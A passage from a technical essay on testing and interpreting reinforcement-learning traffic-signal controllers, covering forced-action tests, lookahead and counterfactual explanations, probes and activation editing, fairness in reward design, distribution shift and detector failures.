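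This test cannot distinguish "switch at 50%" from "switch when empty and at 50%". Both rules hold the green for 45 seconds, because the busier lane empties long before the fifth vehicle arrives in the quieter lane. Raising the quieter lane's arrivals to 0.4 vehicles per second separates the two rules. That lane then reaches five vehicles only 7.5 seconds into the green, while the lane with the green still holds about four. The 50% rule switches then, but the combined rule holds the green until 20 seconds. The junction couldn't cope with that much traffic for long, but the test needs only one green.

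Researchers often change demand to test whether a controller still performs well. In *Reinforcement Learning–Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections*, Alsaqabi (2026) trained a PPO controller on traffic counts from Kuwait. The controller cut average delay by 46% compared with fixed timing and 34% compared with actuated control, and the gains persisted when demand rose or fell by 15%. Kwesiga and colleagues found that a controller trained on one pattern of trips did well on similar patterns but worse on very different ones.

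The same runs could help identify the rule if the researchers also recorded how long each green lasted and the queues when it ended. In the worked example, cutting both lanes' arrivals by 15% would give greens of about 11 seconds under "switch when empty", 24 under "switch at 50%" and 20 under the timer.

### Forcing the other action

An analyst can also override the controller once and then hand back control. This distinguishes the three rules even in the original traffic, with 0.2 vehicles per second on both lanes.

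If the analyst ends one lane's green after 10 seconds instead of 20, the number of vehicles in that lane falls from six to three, at 0.3 per second. The other lane holds four vehicles when its green begins, after 20 seconds of red. Under "switch at 50%", the new green lasts 5 seconds, because the three leftover vehicles and two new arrivals bring the first lane to five, the switching threshold. Under "switch when empty" it lasts 13.3 seconds, and under the timer 20. If the controller makes decisions every 5 seconds, the three greens last 5, 15 and 20 seconds, which are still easy to tell apart.

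The analyst can also force an action to test whether the controller's own choice was a good one. The analyst saves the simulation just before a decision, then runs it once with the controller's choice and once with the alternative. The controller makes all later decisions in both runs, and the analyst compares how long vehicles wait. If the alternative starts to reduce waiting when three vehicles are queued, but the controller switches only at five, its threshold is too high for that traffic.

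Both runs need the same traffic. By default, SUMO doesn't save the state of its random number generators, so a reloaded run will differ from the original even if the signal behaves the same way. SUMO has an option to save it, but the internal state of the lane-changing model and of some car-following models is still lost. Repeating the comparison with many random seeds is therefore safer than using one pair of runs. The two runs also end up at different points in the signal cycle, so it's better to compare them over many cycles than up to one fixed moment.

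### Simulating what follows each action

Gozlan and Goldman call their lookahead method SPOT, for Sampling Policy Observation Tree. At the current state, it samples 100 actions from the policy's probabilities and groups identical ones. For each distinct action, it runs the simulator to the next decision and labels the branch with the number of times that action was sampled. It repeats this from every new state until the tree is three decisions deep.

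The program then follows two paths through the tree. One takes the most frequently drawn action at every level. The other starts with the second most frequent action and takes the most frequent one at every later level. A scoring system compares how queues, rewards and estimated values develop along the two paths, and advises a human operator to trust the controller, watch it or intervene.

Gozlan and Goldman tried this on a single four-way junction in SUMO-RL. The controller, trained with PPO for 100,000 steps, has 21 inputs and chooses among four phases every 5 seconds, with a minimum green of 5 seconds and 2 seconds of yellow at each change. The reward is the change in cumulative waiting time. The tree extends about 15 seconds into the future.

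Ten minutes into a run, a stationary vehicle was placed on the northbound lane, upstream of the area the sensors cover, and left there for ten minutes. A queue formed behind it, but the controller's input for that lane still showed light traffic. Ten seconds after the blockage began, the controller strongly favoured keeping its current phase. SHAP, which uses only the current inputs, showed nothing unusual. SPOT recommended that the operator intervene and switch phase, because simulated waiting was lower with the switch. At a later decision during the same blockage, it recommended trusting the controller.

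SPOT did not detect the blockage itself, because the states in its tree use the same sensor readings, and the blocked lane looks quiet at every level. The tree can show only the later effects on traffic, and only because the simulator contains the stationary vehicle. At a real junction, a simulator that relied on the same sensors would leave the vehicle out, so SPOT might never give a warning.

The evidence is one case study, and Gozlan and Goldman leave user tests to future work. Running the same ten seconds without the stationary vehicle would be an easy way to check whether the blockage was the reason for the advice to intervene, since few vehicles can have queued behind it by then.

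The counts on a tree's first branches are the most useful part for testing a suspected threshold. An analyst could build trees from states that differ only in having three, four, five or six waiting vehicles, and find the number at which the majority of the 100 draws changes from keep to switch. A PPO network already outputs the probabilities that these counts estimate, so reading them directly for each number of vehicles would be quicker and more exact.

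The tree adds information about consequences, but it is least reliable near the threshold. Gozlan and Goldman prove that when all actions are almost equally likely, the most frequently drawn action is no better than a random guess at the policy's preferred one, so with two actions it is wrong about half the time. Far from the threshold, the tree may have no alternative to compare. If the alternative has a probability of 1%, 100 draws will miss it in about 37% of cases.

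### Searching for a state where the action changes

A counterfactual explanation of a controller's decision describes a similar state in which the controller would act differently. If the controller keeps the green with four vehicles waiting and switches with five, and nothing else differs, the threshold is between four and five vehicles.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) presents EARL, a software library with four ways of finding such states. GANterfactual-RL learns from recorded data to generate a new state directly. The other three, all versions of RACCER, search among states that the controller can reach in a simulator. RACCER-HTS explores a tree of possible actions. RACCER-Advance looks for future actions that would lead to a different decision, and RACCER-Rewind looks for past actions that would have led to one.

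Gajcin and colleagues tested all four on CitiBikes, a simulation based on New York's bike-sharing scheme. In it, a PPO policy with 38 inputs moves bicycles among five stations to prevent shortages.

| Method | States that were possible | Share of inputs changed | Time per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | 82% | 69% | under 1 millisecond |
| RACCER-HTS | 100% | 31% | 191 seconds |
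| RACCER-Advance | 100% | 57% | 35 seconds |
| RACCER-Rewind | 100% | 59% | 71 seconds |

A state counted as possible if it passed checks such as whether every station had room for its bicycles. The generated states failed these checks in 18% of cases. GANterfactual-RL also needed 14 to 16 hours of training before it could generate any states.

None of these results would locate a threshold directly. Even RACCER-HTS changed about 12 of the 38 inputs, and any of them might have caused the different action. Starting from the counterfactual, the analyst could set the changed inputs back to their original values one at a time, note which one restores the original action, and then sweep that input to look for a threshold.

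The choice of states also matters. Gajcin and colleagues explained 100 decisions for which the best and worst actions led to very different outcomes. Like VIPER's weighting, this selection underrepresents the states near a keep/switch controller's threshold.

In the worked example, looking forward would not show which of the three rules the controller follows. Fifteen seconds into the green, the served lane has 1.5 vehicles, the waiting lane has four, and the controller keeps the phase. The nearest future state with a different action comes 5 seconds later, when the served lane is empty, the waiting lane is half full and the green is 20 seconds old. That state fits all three rules, as the log did. RACCER-Rewind has a better chance because it can change an earlier action. If it ended the previous green after 10 seconds, it would reproduce the forced-switch test.

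Gajcin and colleagues did not test whether people find the explanations useful. The RACCER methods also need a simulator that can restart from any chosen state.

### Predicting when the consequences come

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025) found a learned threshold by changing one input by one unit. They trained a simulated taxi to collect a passenger and reach a destination without running out of fuel. Each move uses one unit of fuel and has a 10% chance of failing because of traffic. The taxi loses 100 points if it runs out of fuel and gains 20 for a successful trip.

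A Q value adds up expected future rewards without showing when they are likely to arrive. Temporal policy decomposition separates the sum into time steps. For a chosen event, it learns the expected number of occurrences within one step, two steps and so on, and subtracts each total from the next to get the probability at each step. It can do this for any action, including those the policy would not choose.

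Ruggeri and colleagues compared two states that differed only in fuel. With 10 units, the taxi was most likely to collect the passenger after four or five steps and finish after nine or ten. With 9 units, it was likely to refuel first and not collect the passenger until about step 18 or later. They describe this as the fuel threshold the policy has learned. The comparison used only one starting position, and the threshold would presumably be lower nearer the destination.

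Changing the fuel showed where the threshold was, and the predictions showed its purpose. At a junction, an analyst could predict the probability of a phase change or a full lane at each of the next 20 decisions, starting first with four waiting vehicles and then with five. If the fifth vehicle only makes the next switch happen one decision earlier, the threshold affects only timing. If keeping the green just above the threshold carries a high predicted risk of a full lane, the rule may exist to prevent overflow.

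Unlike SPOT, this method can learn from recorded transitions and doesn't need a simulator that restarts on demand. But the records must include both actions in the states of interest, and a controller that always switches at five vehicles won't provide examples of keeping the green there. The taxi results suggest some caution in such cases. The predictions were accurate on average, but the largest error in a predicted probability was about 0.28 for actions the policy chose and 0.78 for actions it didn't.

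## Looking for the threshold inside the network

Changing the inputs can show the queue length at which a controller switches, but not whether its network internally represents that the threshold has been passed. To find out, an analyst has to read the network's activations (the numbers its hidden units output) and then change them.

### How two units make a step

Many networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit adds a constant, called its bias, to a weighted sum of its inputs. It outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. One unit therefore produces a ramp, and the difference between two ramps can produce a step. With *b* vehicles in the waiting lane, let

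h₁ = relu(b − 4) and h₂ = relu(b − 5)

| Vehicles waiting | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 6 | 5 | 1 |

The difference rises from 0 to 1 between four and five vehicles, then stays at 1 because both ramps rise at the same rate. A network that switches when the difference exceeds 0.5 has a threshold of five vehicles. If its input is instead *x*, the occupied fraction of a lane with room for 20 vehicles, the same step is relu(20x − 4) − relu(20x − 5). Smaller weights would make the rise more gradual. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Traffic Signal Control based on Interpretable Influence Mechanism* (2024) describes a signal controller built from a related unit, the "biased ReLU", although its purpose is to approximate values accurately and reduce delay.

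A second network could calculate b − 4.5 and switch when the result is positive. It would also switch at five vehicles, but none of its internal values would jump there. The two networks' scores differ in how strongly they favour switching. If a PPO controller used the logistic function to turn each score (h₁ − h₂ − 0.5 for the first network, b − 4.5 for the second) into a probability, the first network would switch 62% of the time with either five or 15 vehicles waiting. The second would switch 62% of the time with five and almost always with 15.

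### Reading activations with a probe

In a trained network with 64 or more units per layer, a step may be spread over many units. A linear probe is a small model that looks for a chosen quantity in all of them at once. To read the number of waiting vehicles, it calculates

estimate = w·h + c

Here *h* is the list of activations in one layer, *w* is a list of weights and *c* is a constant. The analyst runs the controller, records the activations and the true count at every decision, and fits *w* and *c* by linear regression. For a yes/no label such as "at least five waiting", the analyst uses logistic regression instead. The controller's weights stay fixed, and the analyst tests the probe on runs not used to fit it.

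High probe accuracy means little if the waiting queue is one of the controller's inputs, because a probe fitted to the raw inputs would also recover the count perfectly and separate "five or more" from "four or fewer". Comparing probes on the hidden layer and the raw inputs is more useful for a rule that no weighted sum of the two queues can reproduce, such as "switch when at most two vehicles are being served or at least ten are waiting". If the probe on the hidden layer succeeds where the one on the raw inputs fails, the layer has computed part of the rule.

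But that work may not come from training. An untrained network also bends its inputs in many random places, and a probe can combine those bends into something close to the rule. The analyst should therefore fit the same probe to several untrained copies of the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a probe for the sentiment of film reviews did better than chance on a language model with random weights. The title refers to a brain-scanning experiment in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. In the paper's tests, comparing results with those from randomised networks eliminated some false discoveries and made other effects much smaller.

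It also helps to try other cutoffs. If probes for three, five and eight vehicles all work equally well, the layer probably encodes the count itself rather than a threshold at five. In the two-unit network, two and three vehicles both produce activations of zero, so no probe could distinguish them. Eight and nine vehicles can be told apart from h₁ and h₂, but not from their difference. The layer after the step is therefore the best place to look for a "threshold passed" signal.

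### Editing the activations

A probe shows what an analyst can read from the network. To test whether the controller uses that information, the analyst changes the activations along the probe's direction:

h′ = h + δ·w/‖w‖²

‖w‖² is the sum of the squared probe weights, and dividing by it makes the probe's estimate change by exactly δ vehicles. If the controller uses this direction to count vehicles, adding two to the estimate should make it switch at three real vehicles instead of five, and subtracting two should delay the switch until seven. An edit of the same size in a random direction should have much less effect.

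The two-unit network shows how this test can go wrong. The probes 4 + h₁ and 4.5 + (h₁ + h₂)/2 both give the exact count whenever at least five vehicles are waiting. With six vehicles, the activations are 2 and 1. Lowering the first probe's estimate by two vehicles changes them to 0 and 1, so h₁ − h₂ falls to −1 and the controller keeps the phase. Lowering the second probe's estimate by two changes them to 0 and −1, so h₁ − h₂ is still 1 and the controller switches. The probes are equally accurate, but only the first one's direction affects the action. The second edit also produces an activation of −1, which a ReLU cannot output.

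Activation patching avoids such impossible values for individual units by copying activations from another real state. In a network without memory or connections that bypass the layer, copying a whole layer has the same effect as replacing the input, so the analyst copies only some units. In the example, copying h₁ from a state with four vehicles into the state with six makes the controller keep the phase, while copying h₂ does not.

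### Experiments on a maze and a puzzle game

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, patched a network with 3.5 million parameters. The network had been trained to reach a piece of cheese that was always near the top-right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the corner anyway. A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of activations. By looking at plots, the researchers picked out 11 channels that seemed to track the cheese.

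They then copied those channels from other mazes and checked whether the network's preferred move changed at the point where the routes to the cheese and the corner divide. Across 200 mazes, the move changed in 40% when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The 11% is a control that shows how much of the effect came from something other than the location of the cheese. For a signal controller, the equivalent would be to copy units from states with the same waiting queue but a different served queue, and then from states with a different waiting queue.

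Setting one of the 32,768 activations to a high value often steered the network towards the corresponding part of the maze. Moving the real cheese steered it better than editing all 11 channels, so the network must also have tracked the cheese in other ways.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) combined probes with edits to study an agent that they suspected planned its moves. The agent played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8×8 board. For every square, they trained probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next enter the square, if at all, and the direction in which it would next push a box off the square. The smallest probes used the 32 activations at one square and had 160 parameters. They trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000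 others.

The probes did far better than probes on the raw board. This comparison is more informative than it would be for a queue length, because the board shows where the boxes are now but not where the agent will push them. But a linear probe on one square of the raw board has little chance of predicting a route, so it is fairly easy to beat.

The edits are stronger evidence. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without edits, the agent took the short route. The researchers added the probe's direction for "never" to squares on the short route and its direction for the desired move at the start of the long route. They counted an edit as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route.

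| Layer edited | Walking route: probe direction | Walking route: random direction | Box route: probe direction | Box route: random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random directions succeeded surprisingly often in most columns, though their results varied widely. Apparently, disturbing the activations on the short route was sometimes enough to divert the agent. This control makes a success rate of 56% less impressive than it would otherwise seem.

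In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied another Sokoban agent with the same type of network and found they could read much of its plan from individual channels, without a probe. They identified 59 channels that hold the planned paths. Erasing what these channels had stored from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. Part of that gap comes from erasing more channels, but erasing a random 37 of the path channels still caused a 41.3% drop.

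Taufeeque and colleagues also tried to change the agent's next move in 10,000 ordinary situations. Editing the channels for box movement succeeded in 86.3% of cases, and editing along a probe's direction succeeded in 82.5%. For the agent's own movement, editing the channels succeeded in 53.2% of cases and editing along a probe's direction in 20.7%. They explain that the agent-movement channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and they did not exclude cases where it was. Editing the channels still worked much more often than editing along the probe's direction, so a weak result from a probe's direction doesn't mean that the network lacks the information or ignores it.

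### Agents that decide when to leave

*Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents* (Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues, 2022) describes a closer parallel to a keep/switch controller. The agents collected reward from one of two patches. The reward shrank with every step they stayed, and the other patch had refilled but took time to reach. The shrinking reward resembles a draining queue, and the travel time the lost time at a phase change. The agents stayed about ten steps longer for each extra metre between the patches.

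The agents had memory through a recurrent layer, which carries activations from one step to the next. In one agent, the activity of some memory units rose while it was on a patch. The activity rose more steeply before early departures and reached a similar level just before the agent left. This looks like a quantity building up to a threshold. When the patches were further apart, the activity rose further before the agent left, so the threshold, if there was one, wasn't fixed. Wispinski and colleagues caution that the pattern doesn't prove the agent used this mechanism. Each patch also changed colour as its reward shrank, so the agent may have used a simpler rule based on colour. A direct test would be to raise the activity artificially and check whether the agent leaves early.

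Recordings like these can still distinguish mechanisms that produce similar behaviour. In *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning*, Wispinski, Stone and colleagues (2026) trained agents to judge whether a noisy cloud of dots was moving left or right. An agent can respond faster and more accurately to clear motion either by adding up evidence until it reaches a threshold or by waiting for one extreme sample. In agents with a recurrent layer, about 73% of the units in that layer showed a build-up of activity that depended on motion strength. Agents without a recurrent layer appeared to respond to a single extreme sample. Similarly, a signal controller with memory could either add up waiting cars over time, as the SOTL counter does, or respond to the current queue.

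Memory also complicates the editing of activations. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* that the memory of trained agents settled into a repeating loop during repeated tasks and returned to it after a disturbance. If a signal controller behaved like this, the effect of one edit might fade after a single green, and an analyst who measured only the average green length over an hour could miss it.

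### Information that the policy does not use

The main objection to probes is that they can find information that has no influence on the action. In *Represented but Not Used* (2026), Luo, Pan and colleagues measured how often this happens. They gave three language models a navigation task on a 5×5 grid and trained probes to read from the activations which move would leave the shortest remaining path to the goal. In 34% to 58% of the states, depending on the model, the probe identified the best move but the model chose a worse one. The reverse happened in less than 2%.

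Editing along the probe's direction had little consistent effect on the models' choices. Luo and colleagues then measured how the activations changed when they marked a cell of the grid as blocked or free, and used those changes as the edit. This shifted the choices more reliably, mainly in later layers. The two kinds of edit differ much as they do in the two-unit example, where the real change from six vehicles to four lowers h₁ by 2 and h₂ by 1, while the second probe lowers both by 2. However, the models had not been trained on the grid task. A signal controller learns from rewards for its own actions, so it is more likely to use what it represents, but it may still represent something it doesn't use.

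Editing the network's activations partly answers the objection. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) classifies probing as evidence of association and activation patching as evidence from intervention. If changing the decoded queue by two vehicles along the probe's direction shifts the switching point by two vehicles, and random edits do not, the controller almost certainly uses something along that direction. But a successful edit doesn't prove that the network normally works this way. *Position* (2026) lists the assumptions behind patching, including that the edited parts account for every causal route to the output and that the edit does not activate a normally dormant route.

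A failed edit is also hard to interpret, because networks often do the same job in several places. Suppose a controller contains two copies of the five-vehicle step and switches when their sum exceeds 0.5. Deleting either copy changes nothing, although together they determine every switch. *How Do You Act?* (2020) reports that removing 30% of the first-layer units in small control networks usually hurt performance in two tasks that required swinging up a pole or pendulum, but had no effect in a third. Those units might have been useless in the third task, or the remaining ones might have compensated. Deleting groups of units together can help distinguish these explanations.

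### When it is worth doing for a traffic signal

No published study appears to have probed a traffic-signal controller's activations for a threshold or edited them to move one. The closest work, *Decentralized Deep Reinforcement Learning for Network Level Traffic Signal Control* (2020), maps the first layer's activations at different junctions in two dimensions. Activations from inner junctions formed larger clusters than those from junctions at the edge of the road network, which the author attributes to more complicated traffic. The map does not show which activations lead to a phase change.

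For many signal controllers, the extra work of looking inside the network would add little. The controller that Gozlan and Goldman studied has 21 inputs, 16 of which describe the traffic on eight lanes. Those 16 form 120 pairs. Testing every combination of 21 values per input for each pair takes 52,920 runs of the network, which an ordinary computer can finish in seconds if the network is small. Repeating this from a few hundred recorded states would reveal most of what the controller does in ordinary traffic, including where its thresholds are and which inputs move them. It could miss rules that depend on three or more inputs, but a probe might miss them too.

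A network's output can give a first indication of whether it calculates a ratio. Suitable test states would have 2, 4 and 8 vehicles being served and 4, 8 and 16 waiting, so that the ratio of served to waiting is always 0.5. If the network compares this ratio with 0.6 and nothing else affects its preference, it should favour switching equally in all three states. If it instead calculates served − 0.6 × waiting, it gets −0.4, −0.8 and −1.6, so its preference for switching should double each time. A pattern between these two would be a reason to examine the network's internal calculations.

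Probes and edits become more useful when the controller has memory, because the same inputs can then lead to different actions. They also help when the input is a camera image, since nobody can sweep thousands of pixels meaningfully and the queue length is not available as a single number. An engineer who wants to move a threshold without retraining might also be able to do so by editing the units that carry it, but would have to repeat all the behavioural tests afterwards.

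Such work is also becoming easier. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a group of AI agents a trained Sokoban player and asked whether it formed internal plans. The agents had no access to the internet or to the study by Bush and colleagues, which Du and Chung had divided into 11 findings. On average, the agents recovered 8.3 of them. They were better at finding information that probes could read than at using it to change the player's behaviour, so an engineer who delegated this work would need to check the interventions most carefully.

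## When a learned threshold fails

Once an engineer knows the number of cars at which a controller switches, the next step is to check what happens when the queue stays below that number or the controller receives a wrong count.

### Waiting for the fifth car

Suppose a side street must hold five cars before it gets green, and one car arrives every 100 seconds. The fifth car arrives 400 seconds after the first, so the first driver waits nearly seven minutes. If a car came every 20 seconds, the first driver would wait only 80 seconds, so a test in that busier traffic would not reveal the problem. Late at night a fifth car may never come. The side street then gets no green at all, a failure called starvation.

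A reward for low total waiting can favour this rule. Suppose the main road carries 1,620 vehicles per hour, 90% of what it can discharge. Each side-street green stops it for 24 seconds, made up of two 5-second changes and a 14-second minimum green. The formula for K used earlier gives about 1,300 vehicle-seconds of main-road waiting per stop, because the queue takes four minutes to clear. The five side-street drivers together wait only 1,000 vehicle-seconds. The reward also does not depend on how waiting is shared, so one driver waiting 400 seconds counts the same as 40 drivers waiting 10 seconds each.

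Raeis and Leon-Garcia (2021), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Fair Traffic Signal Control*, warn that rewards based on queue length can leave some drivers with intolerably long waits for this reason. In their alternative, a driver who waits *w* seconds costs the controller w + αw² in total, where α sets the weight of fairness. With α at 0.01, a 400-second wait costs 2,000, while 40 waits of 10 seconds cost 440. In the example, this moves the best threshold from five cars to three:

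| Side-street threshold | Longest wait | Cost per second, total waiting only | Cost per second, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cars | 200 s | 5.3 | 7.7 |
| 4 cars | 300 s | 4.7 | 8.8 |
| 5 cars | 400 s | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| 6 cars | 500 s | 4.7 | 14.2 |

Switching at four cars instead of five scores only about 3% worse under the plain reward, and it shortens the longest wait by 100 seconds. Even a small fairness term can therefore make a large difference to the drivers who wait longest.

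Kwesiga and colleagues found a milder form of the problem. Under one unfamiliar demand pattern, their more broadly trained controller beat actuated control on most movements but slightly increased delay for two left turns that each carried 60 vehicles per hour. They suggest that a reward for low overall delay gives such low-volume movements less priority.

A maximum green time is a more direct remedy. If the timer starts when the first car stops at the red light, a limit of 240 seconds changes the rule to "five cars or 240 seconds, whichever comes first". When a car arrives every 100 seconds, the light now changes with three cars waiting. The learned threshold still determines when the light changes if cars arrive every 20 seconds, because the fifth car arrives long before the limit.

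The limit needs checking against the main road's capacity. A limit of 120 seconds would interrupt the main road every 200 seconds and leave it 176 seconds of green. In each 200-second period, 90 vehicles would arrive but only 88 could leave, so the queue would keep growing.

It also matters whether the limit is a hard rule or part of the training. In *A Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Traffic Signal Control*, Satheesh and Powell (2025) train controllers with penalties for greens that last too long and for phases or lights that the controller skips too many times in a row. The training aims to keep the expected total of these penalties below a limit, which still allows individual violations. The skip counts rise only when the phase changes, so they cannot detect a green that never ends. An engineer who wants a guarantee has to enforce the maximum outside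 the neural network.

### Traffic that differs from the training traffic

The traffic in which a controller trains can determine whether it learns a sensible rule. Laval and Zhou (2019), in *Large-Scale Traffic Signal Control Using Machine Learning*, trained controllers on a simulated grid of streets with a constant number of vehicles. They rewarded each controller for the flow through its junction, relative to the flow under a simple rule that gives green to the longest queue. Controllers trained in free-flowing traffic worked well in all conditions. Those trained with more than 75% of the road space occupied did very poorly in all conditions. At 85% occupancy, training produced a controller that gave green to an empty road while the crossing road was full.

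Their explanation is that signals have little influence on a jammed road network. Every approach has a queue, and cars can leave only as fast as space opens up ahead, so almost any signal choice lets the same number through. Above 75% occupancy, even neural networks with random weights performed as well as the longest-queue rule. Keeping the current phase then earns nearly the same reward as switching, so the reward does little to determine whether or where a threshold forms during training.

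This is early work in a very simplified traffic model, in which cars move from cell to cell and turn at random. The later version, *Congested Urban Networks Tend to Be Insensitive to Signal Settings* (Laval and Zhou, 2020), makes the weaker claim that controllers trained in free flow roughly match the longest-queue rule. It reports consistent results in SUMO for the congested case.

The later version also reports that the controllers trained in congestion tend to give green to the shortest queue. A road that has just had green usually has the shortest queue, so it keeps the green, and after a few changes the lights stop changing. In some congested networks where few drivers turned, these permanent greens moved more traffic in total than the longest-queue rule, so a reward for flow can favour starving some roads of green. Laval and Zhou could not explain why training led to this rule instead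 of a random one, and advised training only in free-flowing traffic.

Recent studies favour training on varied traffic. Kwesiga and colleagues trained a second controller on three patterns of trips instead of one. The two controllers performed about equally well on the pattern both had seen. On the least familiar pattern, the single-pattern controller caused more delay than actuated control for eastbound traffic, while the three-pattern controller still outperformed actuated control on most movements. The broader training took about 1,250 episodes to settle instead of 500. All the patterns used between 50% and 105% of the junction's capacity, so the experiment does not test Laval and Zhou's advice about jammed networks.

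In *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control*, Pei, Borger and colleagues (2025) estimated which mixtures of demand were worst for their controllers, then trained the controllers further on those mixtures. On a nine-junction grid based on central Athens, this shortened queues by up to 51% in the worst scenario.

More varied training does not prevent every failure. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (Taschin, Lazraq and colleagues, 2025) gives traffic-signal examples of two kinds of change. In a covariate shift, the controller meets queues that were rare in training, and more data can help. In a concept shift, the same queue is followed by different traffic. Five cars on a side street at 8 a.m. may be the front of a long platoon, while five at midnight may be the last for ten minutes.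 A controller that receives only the queue has to treat both cases alike, however much it trains. Taschin and colleagues also tested MetaLight, a method designed to adapt quickly to new traffic, and found errors of up to 22% in some conditions.

An engineer can at least measure how far traffic has moved from the training data. Traffic engineers compare two hourly flows, A and B, with the GEH statistic:

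GEH = √(2(A − B)²/(A + B))

Traffic modellers usually accept GEH values below 5. In the earlier example of a main road and a side road, growth on the side road from 180 to about 260 vehicles per hour changed the best rule from holding the green to switching once the main queue clears. The GEH for that increase in flow is 5.4, so a check against the usual limit would have flagged it.

In *Quantifying Distribution Shift in Traffic Signal Control with Histogram-Based GEH Distance*, Taschin and Tonguz (2025) applied a version of this statistic to five-minute counts for each movement and counted the intervals in which it exceeded 5. They trained or calibrated controllers on each of 20 traffic scenarios and tested each controller on all 20. A larger distance generally meant longer journeys, and the relationship was stronger for the learned controller than for an actuated one. The measure ignores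 how far an interval exceeds 5, so it treats moderate and extreme differences alike.

### Detectors that stick, saturate or miss cars

A threshold rule is sensitive to a frozen detector because the reading stays on one side of the threshold. The effect depends on the rule. In this table, each lane has room for 20 cars and the signal has no maximum green:

| Rule for switching | Frozen detector | Frozen at empty | Frozen at full |
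|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting lane has 10 or more | waiting lane | never switches | switches when the minimum green ends |
| Served lane has 2 or fewer | served lane | switches when the minimum green ends | never switches |
| Served/waiting is below 0.5 | waiting lane | never switches | switches once the served lane has fewer than 10 |
| Served/waiting is below 0.5 | served lane | switches when the minimum green ends, if anyone is waiting | never switches |

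Switching too often can be as harmful as never switching. If both roads get 10-second greens and each change takes 5 seconds, the main road has a green light for a third of the time, so it can let through only 600 vehicles per hour, fewer than the 720 that arrive in the original worked example.

A working detector can cause the same failure. If a controller learned a threshold of ten cars from counts of the whole lane, but the installed camera covers only the first eight cars, the count never reaches ten. In Gozlan and Goldman's test, a vehicle stalled upstream of the sensors likewise made a blocked lane look quiet.

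When a detector misses vehicles, the real threshold rises, as in the earlier example of partial radio detection. On the side street where one car arrives every 100 seconds, the first driver waits about 15 minutes instead of seven if the detector misses every second car. *Stability-Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneity-Aware Composite Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control* (2026) reports that increasing the share of vehicles missed on affected lanes did more harm than increasing the number of affected lanes.

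*Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) compared many such mismatches by training controllers in one simulator and running them in a modified one. Among the sensing problems, a shorter detection zone typically increased travel time the most, and failed lane detectors increased it the least. But travel time is averaged over all vehicles, so a small increase does not rule out a very long wait on one quiet lane. Remedies for failed detectors sometimes made matters worse. The most reliable remedy for sensing errors was to estimate the true reading and give the controller that estimate.

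In *MDRC*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a system of this kind. In simulations with missing sensor data, it shortened average travel time by 12.75%. They also tested it on an hour of real roadside measurements with half the detector channels switched off. However, a separate monitor must first register that a detector has failed.

That is difficult on a quiet street, where a detector stuck on empty looks the same as one with no traffic to detect. If cars arrive at random at an average of one every 100 seconds, a five-minute gap has a probability of about 5% and a ten-minute gap about 0.25%. A monitor that waits for a ten-minute gap will raise few false alarms, but a driver may have been waiting for most of that time. The signal therefore needs to serve the street occasionally even when the detector shows no cars.

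### Requirements for use on a real street

In *The Real Deal*, Chen, Fang and Sadeh (2022) reviewed the obstacles to using learned controllers on real streets and knew of no case where anyone had done so. They noted that wear often damages detectors in the road surface and that cameras are less accurate at night and in bad weather. A threshold measured in daylight may therefore correspond to a different real queue after dark. They also cited a survey of 160 papers on learned signal control, only one of which considered pedestrians.

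Chen and colleagues argue that agencies need to be able to assess a controller's decisions both before and after it makes them. A known threshold, such as "switches at five cars", helps because an engineer can compare it with local policy and, after a complaint, check whether the signal followed it. But the threshold does not settle who is responsible for a harmful decision, and Chen and colleagues call for more work on that question.

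Adding safety limits after training may reduce performance only slightly. In the tests by Al Rafi and colleagues, imposing minimum and maximum green times and forbidding some phase changes caused some of the smallest losses. Restricting the controller to allowed actions reduced those losses further. Delays between a decision and the change of lights caused the largest losses. With a 20-second countdown and a car arriving every two seconds, ten more cars join the queue after the controller decides to switch.

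Li and colleagues also tested their system on hardware, connecting it to physical sensors and a commercial signal controller for about nine hours. The system had a decision available in 99.79% of 32,389 cycles. In the remaining 70 or so cycles, the signal needed a fallback.

Cities are already using AI to adjust signals. *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (*Beijing Daily*, 北京日报, June 2026) describes a system at 19 junctions that lengthens greens by 1 to 15 seconds when traffic is heavy. Average speeds rose by about 21% in an area containing 13 of the junctions. *“AI交警”上岗北京朝阳62个路口，朝阳路等灯次数少了一半* (*Beijing Daily*, August 2026) describes another system at 62 junctions, where average delay at the main ones fell by at least 15%. Neither article mentions reinforcement learning or gives the longest wait on a side street, so both are weak evidence about learned thresholds.

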